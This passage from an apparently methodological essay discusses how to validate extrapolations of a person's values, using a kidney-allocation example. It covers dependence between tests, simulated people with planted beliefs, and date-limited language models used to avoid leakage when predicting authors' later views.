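| The person's own answers depend on how the question is put | The person may have no settled view | Test against a range of acceptable answers |
| Passes every test, and other people's extrapolations fail | It is faithful on these topics | Try a topic missing from the source |

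Extrapolation B, that a criminal record should count somewhat, fits the first row, and extrapolation A, that it should not count, fits the second. The two rows describe opposite sides of the same conflict, so testing only A or only B would have given an incomplete picture of Mara's values.

The slow judgments from week 5 can help settle a dispute between the predictive view and the endorsement view. Suppose 60 people accept an extrapolation that conflicts with their quick choices. They made their slow judgments before reading any arguments, so the arguments can't have influenced those judgments. If the slow judgments match the accepted extrapolation for 45 of the 60, endorsement probably captures something that quick choices miss. If they match for only 15, people are probably accepting extrapolations they wouldn't have reached by thinking the cases through.

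### Why the results cannot be multiplied

A study can combine the test results into one probability by multiplying odds. Suppose people accept 90% of faithful extrapolations and 20% of unfaithful ones. Mara's acceptance of an extrapolation then moves even odds to 4.5 to 1 in its favour. If readers find support in the source for 80% of faithful extrapolations and 40% of unfaithful ones, their approval doubles the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. This calculation assumes that, among faithful extrapolations and among unfaithful ones, readers are no more likely to approve the extrapolations Mara accepts than the ones she rejects.

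This is correct only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose that the unfaithful extrapolations people accept are all generic, such as "need comes first, but fairness matters too". Readers will find a claim like that in almost any statement about kidneys, say 80% of the time. Here is what happens to 100 faithful extrapolations and 100 unfaithful ones:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Odds |
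|---|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | 90 | 20 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Readers accept too, if mistakes are independent | 72 | 8 | 9 to 1 |
| Readers accept too, if the accepted mistakes are generic | 72 | 16 | 4.5 to 1 |

In the last row the readers add nothing, even though they still reject 60 of the 100 unfaithful extrapolations. The ones they catch are mostly those the person had already rejected. In general, the second test is worth

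(share of faithful extrapolations that pass it, among those that passed the first test) / (the same share for unfaithful ones)

and the investigator can't get this by studying the tests separately.

Generic answers are a realistic worry. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had several models answer 17 decision-making tasks as particular people. The models matched the overall pattern of each person's answers fairly well, but most correlations across people were below 0.3, and for about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than chance.

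The investigator can use the decoys, which are extrapolations of other people's values, to measure the dependence between the two tests' mistakes. Every participant rates some decoys, and readers check the same ones against that participant's statement. The investigator then counts how many pass both tests. Suppose participants accept 20% of the decoys and readers accept 40%. If the mistakes were independent, about 8% would pass both tests. If 16% pass both, the tests share a weakness, and the investigator should use 16% as the false-positive rate of the combined tests.

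A second problem is that the tests may measure different things, even if they are independent. Suppose the prediction test favours B by 3 to 1 as an account of Mara's present judgments, and the readers favour A by 3 to 1 as an account of her text. Multiplying these results gives even odds, which hides the conflict between her choices and her statement. That conflict is more informative than any average of the two results, so they are best reported side by side, with the target of each test stated.

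### Simulated people with planted values

So far the investigator has had no way to check the verdicts, because nobody knows for certain what Mara's values imply. A known-answer trial runs the same tests on cases where the answer is known in advance. For example, the investigator can invent people, give each a set of values and biases, and see whether the study recovers both. Shah and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with agents in small grids, but without statements or readers.

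For the kidney study, the investigator could create four groups of 50 simulated people:

| Group | What the investigator plants | What the study should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A belief that a violent conviction should cost 3 points of need | B |
| 2 | A belief that it should cost nothing, and a prejudice worth 3 points | A |
| 3 | No settled belief, so the answer depends on which question comes first | The matter is open |
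| 4 | The commonest view among the real participants | The common view, with no person-specific gain |

A simple program makes the choices, with some random error. A language model writes each statement from the planted beliefs, without any information about the prejudice. Groups 1 and 2 then choose in the same way, so the prediction test will favour B for both. The trial would show how often the other tests correct this for group 2. If the full study returns A for 45 of the 50 people in group 2, the extra tests are worth running, which counts against relying on prediction alone. If it returns A for only 10, the extra tests leave most of the errors uncorrected.

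Group 3 addresses the concern that there may not always be a single answer. An extrapolator that confidently names A or B for these people has made up a view for them. The trial can show whether the study would detect people like those in group 3, but not whether real people resemble them.

The simulated people also need a rule for accepting extrapolations, and this is the weakest part of the trial. The investigator could have them accept 90% of claims that match their planted beliefs, then gradually raise their acceptance of other claims from 20% to 60% and note when the study's conclusions become wrong. This shows how much undeserved acceptance would invalidate the conclusions, but measuring how much actually occurs requires real people.

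A planted bias may not take hold if a language model plays each person from start to finish, though that might seem more lifelike than using a program. Zhang and Ma tested whether twins show omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on which of five models they were built on. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects tested. The researchers hadn't instructed the twins to be biased, so a direct instruction might work better. But it might also plant more than the investigator intended, whereas a program adds only what the investigator puts in. Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model someone is 65 may lead it to assume that the person is retired or in poor health, and planting a prejudice against offenders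 could similarly make the model harsher in general.

### An author's early writings

Known answers can come from real people too. The investigator extrapolates from an author's early writing and compares the result with the views the author published decades later. This is one of the few ways to test extrapolations at Yudkowsky's medium distance, which predict what someone would think only after long education and argument.

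The obvious problem is leakage. A current language model was probably trained on the author's later books, or at least reviews of them, and may recall the answer instead of working it out. Instructing it to ignore everything after a certain date isn't enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work in which models recalled economic figures even when instructed to respect a historical cut-off. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, make the same point about models instructed to play someone from the past.

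Models trained only on text up to a set date are a better solution. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, which would suit living authors, and others with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) published before the First World War, then tested its knowledge of later events. The better-informed of its two conversational versions gave the right year and correct details for 0.1% of events after its cut-off, or 0.6% under a looser standard that ignored the year.

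Those numbers offer limited reassurance, because the same version scored only 6.2% and 20.3% on events before the cut-off. A model that recalls so little of its training data will seldom reveal a leak. Some leaks occurred because library records dated a journal by its first issue, so volumes from decades later passed as old. Luo and colleagues traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this error. They also warn that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in without being detected by their tests. That is the worst kind of leak for extrapolating someone's values, because a model with modern attitudes would seem to predict the change in every author who became more liberal.

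Date-limited models are also weak. On a standard test of common sense with four options per question, the 1913 model scored 36%, while a smaller modern model scored 66%. If a date-limited model extrapolates an author badly, it may not be good enough at reading. Comparing it with a modern model won't separate skill from hindsight, because Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cut-off. A fairer baseline is the same model given a different author's early writings.

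The surest way to prevent leakage is to lock extrapolations of living authors' values today and score them in ten years. This lets an investigator use the strongest model available, because its training data can't contain the answers.

Waiting doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the world changes along with the author. Someone might have argued in 1975 that kidneys should go to young patients because old patients rarely survived the operation. If better drugs later improved those odds and the author dropped the age limit, the underlying value may not have changed. Or a violent offender may have killed the author's brother, after which the author wrote that offenders should wait behind other patients. An extrapolation that predicted leniency would be wrong about what the author later wrote, but it might have been right about where the early views were heading.

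Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, builds this into an account of what a copy of a person would have to reproduce. Events with lasting consequences for someone's goals or commitments are a separate term from the person's character and memory and from the way experience changes them. Brunet concludes that a good copy should give the right probabilities for the responses the person might have had, and shouldn't be expected to follow the one path that the person's life happened to take. Testing those probabilities requires many lives. If the extrapolator gives each of 50 authors a 70% chance of becoming more lenient about crime, roughly 35 should do so.

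The investigator can remove some of the effect of public events by giving the extrapolator a dated list of them that leaves out how the author reacted. The investigator can also compare the author with contemporaries who started with similar views. If they all softened by about the same amount, an extrapolation that predicts softening has captured the period more than the person. Private events are harder to account for. The investigator can ask a living author what changed their mind, but knowing how things turned out may affect the author's answer.

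With these precautions, the trial could test the source-fidelity view against the predictive one. For each author, readers list what follows from the early principles, and the extrapolator forecasts later judgments from the early ones. Where the two disagree, the author's later position shows which was the better guide to reflection over many years, at least on average across many authors. The trial is much less useful for deciding whether people's values have a single destination, because two authors who began in agreement and ended far apart may have had values that could develop either way, or they may have had different experiences.
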